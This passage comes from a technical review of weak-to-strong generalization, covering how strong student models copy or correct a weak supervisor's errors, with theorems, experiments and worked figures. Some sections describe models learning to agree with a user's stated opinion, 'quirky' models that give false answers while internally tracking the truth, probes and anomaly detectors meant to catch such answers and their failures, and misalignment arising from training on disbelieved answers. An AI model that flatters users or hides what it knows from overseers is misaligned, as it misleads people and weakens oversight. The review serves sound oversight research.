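- CE is the cross-entropy, a penalty for predictions that don't match a target. Here the student's prediction comes first and the target second.
- f̂_t(x) is the student's own prediction turned into a definite answer: 1 if f(x) is above a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. The team set t so that exactly half the items in each training batch counted as yes, because about half the answers in these datasets were yes.
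- α is the weight on the student's own answer. It rises from 0 over the first fifth of training, up to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

The first part of the formula is ordinary training on the weak labels. The second part makes the student more certain of whatever it already predicts.

Together they have the same effect as training on a blended target, (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂_t(x). Suppose the correct answer is yes, the supervisor gives it a probability of 0.3, and the student gives it 0.8. Plain training pulls the student down towards 0.3. With α at 0.75 and a threshold near 0.5, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825, so the student's probability barely changes. With α at 0.5, the target is 0.65, so the student's probability falls but it still answers yes.

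With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students, which have less knowledge of their own to preserve.

The gain seems to come from the student copying fewer of its supervisor's mistakes, as the team had hoped. This was also the main reason the student agreed with its supervisor less often. In a few of the most successful cases, it matched the correct answers more closely than the labels it had trained on. Overfitting also fell. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, using correct answers instead of weak labels to choose the best stopping point had raised PGR by 15 points. With the confidence loss, it raised PGR by only about 5.

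In the comparison of the six label sets, the confidence loss could help even when the errors were easy to imitate. But it depends on the student being right when the second term takes effect. If the student has already copied a mistake, that term makes it more certain of the mistake. This is a particular risk with very easy errors, which the student may learn while α is still small.

### A label written into the question

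The third experiment made copying as easy as possible. Burns and colleagues ended every prompt with either "I think this is correct. What do you think?" or "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?", depending on the supervisor's label, so the student could reproduce every label by reading one word.

| Training method | Average PGR, original tasks | Average PGR, label in the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
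| Plain training | about 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| Confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

Plain training recovered essentially none of the gap. The confidence loss did little better on average, but its results varied widely, and it recovered a meaningful part of the gap on several tasks. It probably failed on the others because the student became confident in the supervisor's answer almost at once, so both parts of the loss pushed it toward that answer.

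This may be the cleanest of the three experiments, because it changed only how easily the student could predict the supervisor's errors. The supervisor made the same mistakes on the same questions, so its labels were just as accurate. This change alone reduced PGR from about 0.8 to nearly zero.

It is also an extreme case, since a real supervisor's verdict doesn't usually appear in the question. But the added sentence looks much like a user giving an opinion and asking for a second one. When every label matches the stated opinion, training teaches the student to agree with the user. People who rate chatbots can create a milder version of this if they mention what they believe and then reward answers that confirm it.

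### Larger students copied less

On the original tasks, students trained in the plain way agreed with their supervisor more often than the supervisor was right. A student that learned only the supervisor's correct answers couldn't do this, so the students must have shared some of the supervisor's mistakes, and may have copied them. This happened in language tasks, chess puzzles and chatbot preferences, and at every model size.

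Larger students nevertheless shared fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. This was surprising because a larger model has more capacity to fit whatever labels it receives. Burns and colleagues suggest that large models have difficulty fitting smaller models' errors when training data are limited, and they cite earlier research in which models had similar difficulty matching each other's predictions.

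The trend may not hold for human errors. Larger models generally know more about what people believe, so they could copy more of their errors when the supervisors are human. The experiment with the label in the prompt doesn't establish the direction of the trend with human supervisors, but it shows that the students could copy very well when copying was easy.

The same doubt applies to some of the paper's negative results. Standard ways of discouraging overfitting, such as penalising large weights, gave no significant improvement, but the team notes that they might matter more where the student can fit the weak labels well. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the basic experiment with openly available models, notes more generally that a student could lower its training loss by modelling its supervisors' errors.

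### Were copied errors already the main problem?

Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from these results, for example in an argument in the comments on *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a fictional dialogue about AI risk. A character in the dialogue points out that a network can learn to read handwritten digits even with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label is slightly more common than any single wrong one. If the twenty noisy labels are spread evenly across the ten digits, each digit gets two, and the correct digit has three in all. The character asks why biased human ratings shouldn't also cause only a small loss of performance.

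One optimistic commenter added that networks cope even when the wrong labels tend to be digits easily confused with the right ones, and that OpenAI's students kept improving as they got larger under the same supervisor. A critic replied that the digit experiments had never made a wrong label more common than the right one. When the two were equally common, accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50%. The critic was concerned about mistakes that most human labellers would make, where the wrong answer is the most common label.

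The optimist disagreed, because mislabelling a large share of the ones as sevens is already a simple, predictable error, and it had done surprisingly little harm. The critic answered that the network was learning how often each label occurred and giving the most frequent one, so accuracy should barely change until the wrong label became more common than the right one. Another participant pointed out that accuracy had started falling well before that, perhaps because the noise left the network with too little useful data.

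The critic also made a rough estimate from OpenAI's plots. Suppose the supervisor is right on 60% of the questions. The student agrees with it on about 90% of those, and also on about 70% of the questions that the supervisor gets wrong. The second figure depends heavily on the student's size, and the critic chose a middle value. The student's errors then come from two places:

- 10% of the 60% that the supervisor gets right: 6% of all questions
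- 70% of the 40% that the supervisor gets wrong: 28% of all questions

By this estimate, the student is wrong on 34% of all questions, and the student and its supervisor are both wrong on 28% of all questions. The critic concluded that learning the supervisor's errors was already the main limit on the student's performance.

The optimist replied that larger students shared fewer of these errors, so the problem was shrinking with scale. Another commenter objected that counting all 28 points as copying assumes the student would otherwise have answered every one of those questions correctly. But two models trained on correct labels would still share some mistakes, because some questions are hard for both. When student and supervisor are the same size, almost all their shared mistakes would have occurred anyway. Larger students may share fewer mistakes partly because they are more capable, not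 only because they copy less. The agreement plots couldn't separate these effects because they didn't include a strong model trained on correct labels.

That objection is right, but it doesn't fully answer the critic. Suppose the strong ceiling model misses 10% of the questions the supervisor gets right and 35% of those the supervisor gets wrong. It then misses 20% of all questions, and 14 of those 20 points are errors it shares with the supervisor. Half of the critic's 28 points would therefore have occurred without any copying. The other 14 points account for the whole gap between the student's 66% accuracy and the ceiling's 80%. In this example, the critic overestimates how many errors are copied but is right that copying keeps the student below its ceiling.

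*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* later made the missing comparison, using supervisors with 1 to 3 billion parameters and students with 7 to 9 billion. Students trained on weak labels correctly answered an average of 71.9% of the test questions that the supervisor got wrong but the strong model got right after training on correct labels.

The students missed the other 28.1%, even though the strong model could get them right. A second training run on correct labels would probably have missed a few of them too, so copying accounts for at most 28.1%. This looks like a substantial problem, though smaller than the critic's estimate implies. All these students trained with the confidence loss, and training without it might have produced more copying.

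The students also learned from their supervisors. On questions that the supervisor got right and the strong model trained on correct labels got wrong, the students answered 42.2% correctly, so a weak supervisor can contribute knowledge of its own.

Across 180 training runs, students gained more on tasks where their mistakes before training overlapped less with the supervisor's. The correlation between error similarity and gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models, so that difference may explain much of the original correlation. The paper doesn't claim to show causation, which would require making a model's errors less similar without harming its ability. Injecting errors comes close to doing this for the supervisor, so the 2023 experiments are worth repeating with newer models.

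All three commenters based their arguments on supervisors that made natural mistakes. The commenter who objected to the calculation thought the best reason to doubt the optimistic reading was the appendix, where students copied heavily once the errors were easy to predict. Another participant expected that well-timed early stopping could keep performance from falling as students grow, at least on most tasks, but that performance would level off because training would have to stop so soon.

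### Later tests with automatic checkers

No one seems to have published a rerun of the six matched label sets on newer models. The closest controlled comparisons come from reinforcement learning, where an automatic checker rewards a model's answers. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in such checkers and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate.

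For random errors there is a simple prediction. If a checker accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of correct ones, the strength of the training signal is proportional to

J = 1 − a − b

A checker that rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones has a J of 0.6, so the model should learn more slowly but still improve. At J = 0 the model learns nothing, and below 0 it learns to give wrong answers.

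Some results fit this well. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, the researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, for a J of just 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.02% on competition mathematics problems, compared with 75.85% without the errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study with only 30% of rewards reversed. In another study, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending largely on the model. The good results with random flips in 2023 therefore do not hold in general, and part of the damage in the later work may come from details of the training setup.

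Systematic errors don't follow the formula. Egashira and colleagues, whose checker accepted any answer containing a chosen word, also tested many short phrases. They found that the outcome depended mainly on how often the phrase appeared in the model's answers at the start and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. Common phrases led to collapse if they went with bad answers and to a plateau if they went with good ones. Rare phrases that went with bad answers tended to disappear during training and did little harm.

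A collapse would be much less likely with fixed labels, because the number of mistakes in them doesn't change during training. A student that copies all of these mistakes and repeats the pattern on new questions ends up about as accurate as its supervisor.

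## Why predictable errors are copied

In OpenAI's 2023 experiments, students corrected many random errors but copied predictable ones, even when the error rate was the same. A short calculation shows why this should happen, and several later theorems give more exact conditions. The theorems cover simplified models, most of them linear, and their supporting experiments use supervisors with natural errors or simple rules. Their implications for injected errors are therefore still predictions.

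### Two explanations of the same labels

Suppose a supervisor answers yes-or-no questions, a quarter of them about medicine, and gets every medical question wrong and all the others right. Two explanations could account for its labels:

- **Truth plus noise:** the labels are the correct answers, with 25% of them flipped at random.
- **The supervisor's rule:** the labels are the correct answers, reversed whenever the question is about medicine.

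A standard way to compare explanations is to add up how surprising each one makes the data. If an explanation gave a label the probability p, that label costs −ln p, in units called nats. Under truth plus noise, a correct label costs −ln 0.75, or 0.288 nats, and a wrong one costs −ln 0.25, or 1.386. The average is

0.75 × 0.288 + 0.25 × 1.386 ≈ 0.56 nats per label

The supervisor's rule predicts every label, so it costs almost nothing per label. But it is more complicated than the truth alone, and the student pays for that once. Call this cost K. It measures how much less plausible the rule was than truth plus noise before the student saw any labels. The rule becomes the better explanation when

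number of labels > K / 0.56

If K is 500 nats, about the information in 90 characters of plain text, the rule becomes the shorter description after roughly 890 labels. With 100 labels, truth plus noise takes 56 nats and the rule takes 500. With 10,000 labels, truth plus noise takes about 5,600 nats and the rule still takes 500.

No short rule describes random errors, so to reproduce them the student would have to store a list of which labels are wrong. That list takes about 0.56 nats per label, as much as it saves. K then grows as fast as the data, and reproducing the errors never gives a net saving.

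Human errors are probably somewhere between random and fully predictable. Suppose the supervisor gets 80% of medical questions wrong and about 7% of the others, which still makes 25% overall. A student that knows this pattern can't predict every label, so its average loss is about 0.31 nats per label, only 0.25 less than without the pattern. If learning the pattern takes K = 500 nats, the student needs about 2,000 labels before the pattern is worth learning. A student can still learn to copy inconsistent errors, but it needs more labels to do so.

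K is smaller for a misconception that the student has already learned from its training text. If K were 50 instead of 500, about 90 labels would be enough. When OpenAI wrote the supervisor's label into the question, K was close to zero.

### Why a stronger student doesn't always copy

This comparison is equivalent to updating probabilities with Bayes' rule. After n labels, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the supervisor's rule is 0.56n − K. Ten more labels multiply the odds by nearly 280, so the switch to the supervisor's rule is abrupt near the crossing point. The rise and fall in accuracy in OpenAI's experiments fits this pattern, although language models don't calculate these odds during training.

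A student with enough labels won't necessarily copy its supervisor, although the calculation seems to imply that it will, since a larger model should be able to represent anything a smaller one can. Suppose a supervisor gives a good answer 90% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time, at random. A student whose only hypotheses are "always good" and "always bad" can't represent the mixture, so it learns "always good", which fits the labels better. Similarly, someone can learn correct spelling from a book with a few typos, because they have no theory that predicts the typos.

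Copying a smaller model exactly can also take more capacity than that model has, much as emulating an old games console faithfully takes far more processing power than the console has. A somewhat stronger student may therefore be unable to copy its supervisor, while a much stronger one can. This is a reason to doubt that good results will continue as the gap between supervisor and student grows.

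One Bayesian proposal limits the total influence of the weak labels by counting each new label less than the last. If all the labels together count for at most 500 ordinary ones, they supply at most 281 nats of evidence, so a rule with K at 500 never wins. A familiar misconception with K at 50 still would, and a limit tight enough to prevent that would also reduce what the student learns about the task. The proposal is a sketch and has not yet been tested as a training method.

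### The misfit theorem

The two explanations above differ in how well they fit the labels. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turn this into a guarantee. They study regression, where models predict numbers and squared differences measure error. The misfit is the average squared difference between the trained student's predictions and the supervisor's. Their basic theorem has three assumptions:

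- The student finds the best possible fit to the weak labels, as it could with unlimited data.
- The set of functions it can learn is convex, meaning that a weighted average of any two functions in the set is also in the set. This holds when training changes only a model's final linear layer.
- The correct function is in that set.

Under these assumptions,

student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit

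A two-dimensional example shows why students copy predictable errors. The correct function is at (0, 0), and the student can represent only the points on the horizontal axis. Training moves the student to the point on that axis closest to the supervisor. The three supervisors below have the same squared error but produce very different students.

| Supervisor | Supervisor's error | Student | Misfit | Student's error |
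| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 2) | 5 | (1, 0) | 4 | 1 |
| (2, 1) | 5 | (2, 0) | 1 | 4 |
| (√5, 0) | 5 | (√5, 0) | 0 | 5 |

In this example, the result reduces to Pythagoras' theorem. The supervisor's squared distance from the truth equals the misfit plus the student's squared distance from the truth. For a general convex set, the supervisor's squared distance is at least that sum.

The third supervisor is already on the axis, so the closest point is the supervisor itself. The student copies it perfectly and gains nothing. The same is true whenever the student can represent all of its supervisor's errors and has enough data to fit them, because the misfit is then zero and so is the guaranteed gain.

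Charikar and colleagues point out that in their setting the type of disagreement doesn't matter, because all of it moves the student towards the truth. This is compatible with OpenAI's comparison of six sets of labels, in which the type of error mattered a great deal. Misfit is the disagreement that remains after training, and error structure affects how much remains. Scattered flips leave a lot of disagreement because the student can't fit them, while a supervisor's rule that the student can fit leaves almost none.

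In tests on real data, which involved predicting properties of molecules such as how readily they dissolve, the student's gain closely followed the misfit. Ranking supervisors by their error minus the misfit also identified the best of eight students on two of the three datasets. But the simple guarantee did not hold exactly. On one dataset, all eight students had larger errors than the formula allows. Even the best student's error was 1.07, above its limit of 0.90. A more general version of the theorem accounts for this by adding terms for limited data and for a student that can't represent the truth exactly.

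The assumption that the student can represent the truth matters a great deal. Li and Cai constructed two worlds in which the misfit is 1, but the student beats its supervisor in only one of them. This student cannot represent all of the truth, so when it disagrees with the supervisor, it may have dropped something correct.

Most experiments on weak supervision use classification, which the original theorem doesn't cover. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend it to models that predict probabilities. They measure misfit with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Its value depends on the order of the two sets, and their guarantee requires training with the reverse of the usual order.

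This limits what the theorem implies for injected errors. The reversed penalty becomes infinite if the supervisor is completely certain and the student isn't, so the result doesn't cover yes-or-no labels, which edited labels usually are. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) removes two other restrictions, convexity and the student's ability to represent the truth. But bounds of this kind guarantee the student a gain only when the misfit exceeds a leftover error term.

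### When similar questions have correct labels

A student may also correct a wrong label because copying it would mean getting similar items wrong. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call this pseudolabel correction. It requires that wrongly labelled items have enough correctly labelled neighbours, such as paraphrases of the same text, and that the student give most items the same answer as their neighbours.

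For a student that always treats neighbours alike, their bound is

student error ≤ d + α(1 − 1.5c)

Here α is the supervisor's error rate on items with a given correct answer, and d is how often the student disagrees with the weak labels on those items. c measures how well the correctly and wrongly labelled items connect. If c is 0.8, a group containing half of the correctly labelled items neighbours more than 40% of the wrongly labelled ones. The bound applies only if α is below one half and d isn't too large.

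Suppose α is 0.25 and d is 0.20. If c is 0.8, the student's error is at most 0.15, so it must have corrected some of the labels. If c is 0.4, the bound is 0.30, which is higher than the supervisor's error, so improvement isn't guaranteed.

Lang and colleagues tried this on film reviews with a crude supervisor. It labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appeared more often, and otherwise gave no label. A student that only counts words could reproduce this rule perfectly by giving those two words large weights. The researchers instead trained a linear classifier on SentenceBERT features, which place texts with similar meanings close together.

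| Reviews with a label | Measured c | Supervisor's error | Student's error, worst of five runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 35% |

The student corrected many of the mistakes on negative reviews but, on balance, none on positive ones. The theory predicted this difference from the measured values of c, although these were approximations because the true values are too hard to compute. The supervisor's errors follow an exact rule, as injected errors often do, yet the student still corrected some of them. So errors that follow a short rule are not always copied. Copying also depends on whether the student's features make that rule easy to represent.

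The same reasoning suggests that injected errors would be hardest to correct when similar questions share them. If researchers reverse every label on medical questions, a paraphrase of a medical question has the wrong label too, because it is still a medical question. Here c is zero, and the theorem gives no reason to expect any correction. Randomly flipped items should be easier to correct because their neighbours are mostly correct. A persuadable supervisor may be somewhere in between, if it judges the same answer correctly without the confident argument. That would help only if the student treats the two versions as similar.

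### Where the student's better answers come from

A student that doesn't copy an error still needs some source of better answers to be accurate. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyses three possible sources in simple models.

One way a student can do better than its supervisor is by correcting for noise the supervisor has fitted. In the first model, both use ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large weights to the training objective. If the supervisor's penalty was too small, its weights reflect random noise in its training data, and the student can remove some of that noise with its own penalty. With 500 features, 2,000 training examples and a noise variance of 1, the best penalty for the supervisor is 0.25. If the supervisor used that penalty or a larger one, the student can never improve on it this way.

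Pre-training can also help the student outperform its supervisor by pointing it towards the right answer. In this version, the student's penalty is weaker along a direction it learned earlier. If that direction is close enough to the true one, the student can outperform even a supervisor with the ideal penalty. In simulations, students whose learned direction was only weakly related to the truth never outperformed such a supervisor.

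The last source is combining different skills. Moniri and Hassani give the example of conversing in an unfamiliar language, which takes both vocabulary and logical reasoning. A weak supervisor might know the vocabulary but be unable to learn the reasoning. A student that has already learned to reason from other tasks can learn the vocabulary from the supervisor and keep its own reasoning. Moniri and Hassani prove that a simple neural network can do this after one step of training, but note that training it too long on the supervisor's labels could make it forget the harder skill.

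These supervisors are inaccurate because of noise, a poorly chosen penalty or a missing skill, not because of a misconception. Removing noise should help with careless slips, and combining skills may help when a supervisor fails on hard questions. When a supervisor has a misconception, whether the student copies it depends on whether the student's pre-training favours the truth or the mistake. Pre-training might favour the mistake if the misconception is popular, at least when the prompt suggests that a person is grading the answer.

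*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for linear regression. A student can filter out much of the random variation in its supervisor's answers, but anything the supervisor can't represent limits the student's performance. To match the supervisor, the student discards information that it could have learned from correct labels. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* extends this kind of theory to supervisors that have learned accidental patterns.

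A student with few labels may not need any special advantage to avoid copying its supervisor's errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) observes that earlier explanations gave the student more capacity, a different penalty or an early stop. It considers a student with the same capacity and training rule as its supervisor, trained until it can't fit the labels any better. In linear regression, a limited number of labels can still prevent this student from reproducing its supervisor exactly. This protection weakens as labels are added, as it does in the comparison of two explanations.

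Oh and colleagues show that scarce data can also do harm. In their image networks, the student may overfit without losing accuracy or fail to improve on its supervisor, depending on how much data it has. Using few labels is therefore not a dependable way to prevent copying.

### Errors the student already shares

Misfit is known only after training. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* looks for a warning sign before training by measuring how similar the supervisor's mistakes already are to the student's. Its measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), extends the kappa statistic that Geirhos and colleagues used to compare people with image-recognition networks. CAPA counts two models as disagreeing when they choose different wrong answers, and it takes account of how confident each model is.

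For each multiple-choice question, the observed agreement is the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. The average over all questions is A. The agreement expected by chance is

C = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (m − 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct answer, and m is the number of options. Then

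CAPA = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Suppose two models each give the correct answer an average probability of 0.7 on questions with four options. Chance agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3, or 0.52. If their observed agreement is 0.64, CAPA is 0.12/0.48, or 0.25. As with kappa, a score of 0 means agreement at the level of chance, and a negative score means less.

These are the average accuracies over the 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks:

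| Model | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student after training on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Strong ceiling | 86.3% |

These averages give a PGR of about 0.46. Students gained less when their mistakes were already similar to the supervisor's. This similarity alone explained about 72% of the variation in their gains. After controlling for the accuracy gap between the two models, it explained only about 12% of the remaining variation. Similarity is therefore a useful warning sign of small gains, but a much weaker one than it would seem from the 72% alone.

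Researchers who inject a misconception into the supervisor's labels should first check whether the student already makes the same error. If it does, the wrong labels only match its existing answers, and the student will repeat the error after training without having learned it from the supervisor. Comparing the student's answers before and after training would show whether the error was already there.

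Shared errors may also become more common. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* compared each of 130 language models with similarly accurate models from other developers on two sets of difficult questions. Mistakes were more alike among the more accurate models. If that trend continues, an AI supervisor will be less likely to correct its student's errors, even if the two come from different companies.

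## Supervisors with consistent misconceptions

A misconception, unlike a careless slip, makes a pupil get a whole family of questions wrong. A pupil who multiplies only the first term in a bracket turns 2(x + 4) = 14 into 2x + 4 = 14 and answers x = 5 instead of 3. The same mistake gives 7 instead of 3 for 3(x + 6) = 27, and 10 instead of 2 for 5(x + 10) = 60. Anyone who knows the false belief can predict these answers.

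### Building a wrong rule into the answers

For *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote software that deliberately makes this kind of error. It solves linear equations one step at a time, and each misconception replaces one kind of correct step with a wrong one. The software covers 16 types of equation and 20 misconceptions from published lists of pupils' mistakes. They aimed to simulate pupils and train AI tutors, so they didn't use a weak supervisor, but their experiments show what a model learns from answers with these errors.

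The three models had 4 to 8 billion parameters and could already solve at least 90% of the equations. After training on solutions with a single misconception, they reproduced it but also got worse at equations where it didn't apply. *LLM-based Cognitive Models of Students with Misconceptions* (2024) had found a similar trade-off. Adding one correct solution for every four wrong ones restored most of the lost accuracy, and the models still reproduced the misconception 90–95% of the time.

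A weak supervisor with one misconception provides plenty of correct labels on other topics. If this result carries over, those labels will stop the misconception from spreading but won't remove it.

The models needed the written steps to learn the misconceptions reliably. When they saw only the wrong final answers, they reproduced the misconceptions less than 30% of the time, even after 1,600 examples, and for some misconceptions less than 1% of the time. A student may therefore fail to copy an unfamiliar error if it takes several steps and the labels give only the result. Even so, models trained on the final answers from ten misconceptions at once became worse at solving equations correctly. Yes-or-no labels are probably easier to copy, since the student only has to learn when the supervisor is wrong, not which number it would write.

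Training on ten misconceptions went much better with the steps included. The models learned to reproduce the errors, and their accuracy when asked for correct solutions rose from 93% to 98%. A model can evidently hold both a wrong rule and the right one.

### "Quirky" models that answer as Alice or Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to do exactly that. If the prompt contains the name Alice, the model gives the correct answer. If it contains the name Bob, the model follows a false rule. The team wrote 12 sets of questions with two possible answers, each with its own rule, and fine-tuned eight base models on each set, which made 96 quirky models. These are some of the rules:

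| Question | When Bob says yes |
| --- | --- |
| Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | It lies east of the Greenwich meridian |
| Does this city have more than 30,000 people? | It is in one of the ten most populous countries |
| Did this person write this book? | The first name is right |
| Is this review positive? | It contains any of 2,000 positive words |
| Is this sum correct? | The first digit is one too high |

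The rules were meant to produce somewhat plausible mistakes instead of random ones, and some do this better than others. For example, a hurried reader might well judge a review by its positive words, but hardly anyone believes that 23 + 45 = 78.

Mallen and colleagues tested whether the correct answer can still be found inside the model when it answers as Bob. They used probes, simple classifiers that take as input a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. They trained a probe on prompts with Alice's name, where the model answers correctly, and then applied it to prompts with Bob's name. A probe that had only learned to predict the model's output would give Bob's wrong answers on Bob's prompts.

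They scored the probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. For example, if three true statements score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the true statement scores higher in five of the six true-false pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that always ranks false statements higher gets 0.

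The best probe used activations from two versions of each question, one with each possible answer added. It recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts. The gap ran from 0.53, the average for probes trained on Bob's answers, to 0.89, for probes trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts, so the best probe reached about 0.85.

A harder test used only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions for training and the hardest quarter of Bob's for testing. This is closer to real supervision, where people can check only the easy cases. The best probe recovered 75% of the gap on average, with an AUROC of 0.79, but the same method recovered 92% on the hemisphere questions and only 40% on science questions. Probes on the middle layers usually followed the truth, while some on later layers followed the answer the model was about to give.

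Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect when a model was answering as Bob, without showing the detector any examples of Bob. They recorded how the probes' outputs normally varied on Alice's easy questions and flagged prompts whose outputs fell far outside this range. The best detectors reached an average AUROC of 0.95, meaning that on average they scored a hard question for Bob as more unusual than a hard question for Alice 95% of the time.

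That figure now looks too optimistic. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, point out that a detector could succeed just by noticing that the name wasn't Alice. They replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones and tested the detectors on held-out names. On all but one task, detection was no better than before, and it was often much worse. It remained good on arithmetic, but with Llama 3.1 8B it was close to chance on several other tasks. No detector worked for all models and tasks.

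Johnston and colleagues also noticed that the models often learned to answer correctly first and learned Bob's errors later. OpenAI's student models learned in the same order when trained on a small model's labels. The models never learned some of the false rules. On the book-author questions, neither model learned to treat the names differently before it began to overfit.

The experiments with quirky models test whether researchers can read knowledge out of a model with built-in errors. They don't test what a strong student learns from a mistaken supervisor, so the 89% and 75% are not PGRs in the usual sense. The models also had an advantage over such a student, because Alice's half of the data kept training them on correct answers to the same kinds of question. Since Alice is always right, the design can't distinguish a probe that has learned the truth from one that has learned what well-informed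 people believe.

### Training on answers the model disbelieves

*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, in five grades from slightly wrong to nonsensical. On new questions, the model gave answers about as wrong as those it had trained on. But when choosing between a correct answer and a wrong one, it still gave the correct one a higher probability.

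So the model retained some information about the truth, even without correct examples of the same kind. But the more wrong the training answers were, the worse a linear truthfulness probe distinguished them from correct answers after training. Two ways of testing for this information gave different results, which is a reason for caution about the high scores from the quirky models.

The training also led to misaligned answers to unrelated questions. In mathematics, the share of such answers rose from 4% with the mildest errors to more than 60% with the worst. Ordinary misconceptions are presumably closer to the mild end. But a second experiment found a related effect with single false facts, such as a changed outcome of a recent event. Models that still represented the true fact after training were more misaligned than models that accepted the false one.

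The researchers generated the training answers in two ways. In one, they told a model to assert the false fact and never admit that it was false. In the other, they described a world in which the fact was true. The second version produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. A student that learns to repeat a supervisor's misconception while knowing better may therefore pick up misalignment as well as the wrong answer. The size of this effect in weak-to-strong training is unknown, because the errors were injected without a weak supervisor, and most of a weak supervisor's labels would be correct.

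### A supervisor that learned the wrong cue

A supervisor can also learn something like a misconception from spurious correlations, which are accidental patterns in its training data. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, which first appeared in September 2025, uses the example of cows and camels, which are usually photographed in pastures and deserts respectively. A weak model that relies on the background will mislabel a cow standing on sand.

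Photographs with the usual background form the majority group, and the exceptions form the minority group. The researchers control the minority's share in two places:

- η_ℓ is its share in the labelled data that train the supervisor.
- η_u is its share in the unlabelled data, which the supervisor then labels for the student.

The paper's theorem covers linear regression with noisy labels, where both models are able to represent the truth. It gives the student's improvement over its supervisor when the number of examples is large. The formula is simplest if the student and supervisor represent the groups in completely different ways and unlabelled data are plentiful. The improvement is then proportional to

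(p − 1) + D × [(η_t − η_ℓ)² − (η_u − η_ℓ)²]

Here η_t is the minority group's share of the test data, D measures how far apart the two groups are in the supervisor's features, and p (at least 2) measures how complicated the supervisor's representation of the groups is.

If the student's data have the same mix as the supervisor's, the last term is zero and the student always improves on its supervisor. Otherwise the improvement falls in proportion to the square of the difference between the two mixes. For example, with p = 3, D = 40, a supervisor trained with a minority share of 0.4, and a balanced test set, the expression is 2 + 40 × 0.01 = 2.4 when η_u is also 0.4. When η_u is 0.1, it is 2 + 40 × (0.01 − 0.09) = −1.2, so the student is worse than its supervisor, and more unlabelled data won't help.

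This happens because the student can't represent how the supervisor uses the background, so it averages over backgrounds. The average is most accurate on the mix of backgrounds the supervisor trained on.

The researchers tested the prediction on four image datasets, using five vision models in different pairings and training only the final layer. In one dataset, Waterbirds, 5% of the original training pictures show a bird against the less usual background. Supervisors trained on balanced data gave better results when the student's data were more balanced too. When supervisors were trained on the original skewed data, their students gained on all four datasets if the students' own data were equally skewed, but the gain shrank as those data became more balanced. Collecting a balanced set of questions for a biased supervisor to label could therefore make the student worse.

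The proposed fix trains the student a second time. After ordinary training, the researchers keep only the examples on which the student is most confident, and retrain it on the weak labels for those examples with a gentler penalty:

penalty = (1 − P^q) / q

Here p is the student's probability for the weak label, and q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, the loss becomes the usual cross-entropy. If the student gives the weak label a probability of only 1%, the cross-entropy loss is 4.6. With q at 0.5, the loss is 1.8 and cannot exceed 2. Labels that the student considers very unlikely therefore have less influence.

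The conference version of the study reports higher average accuracy than ordinary weak-to-strong training in 67 of 70 comparisons. The table shows the mean relative improvements.

| Dataset | All test images | Worst group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 7.0% | 21.1% |
| BFFHQ (faces) | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| BG-COCO (cats and dogs) | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| ImageNet-9 (objects) | 11.7% | not defined |

Both parts of the method helped. Retraining on all the examples instead of only the confident ones lowered average accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 points, and going back to cross-entropy lowered it by 0.5 to 3.5 points. When the supervisor was trained on skewed data and the student's data were balanced, selecting confident examples helped mostly by removing minority examples, which made the student's data more like the supervisor's. Selection avoids some of the supervisor's worst labels but doesn't correct them.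 Like the confidence loss, it can't remove a mistake that the student has already copied with confidence.

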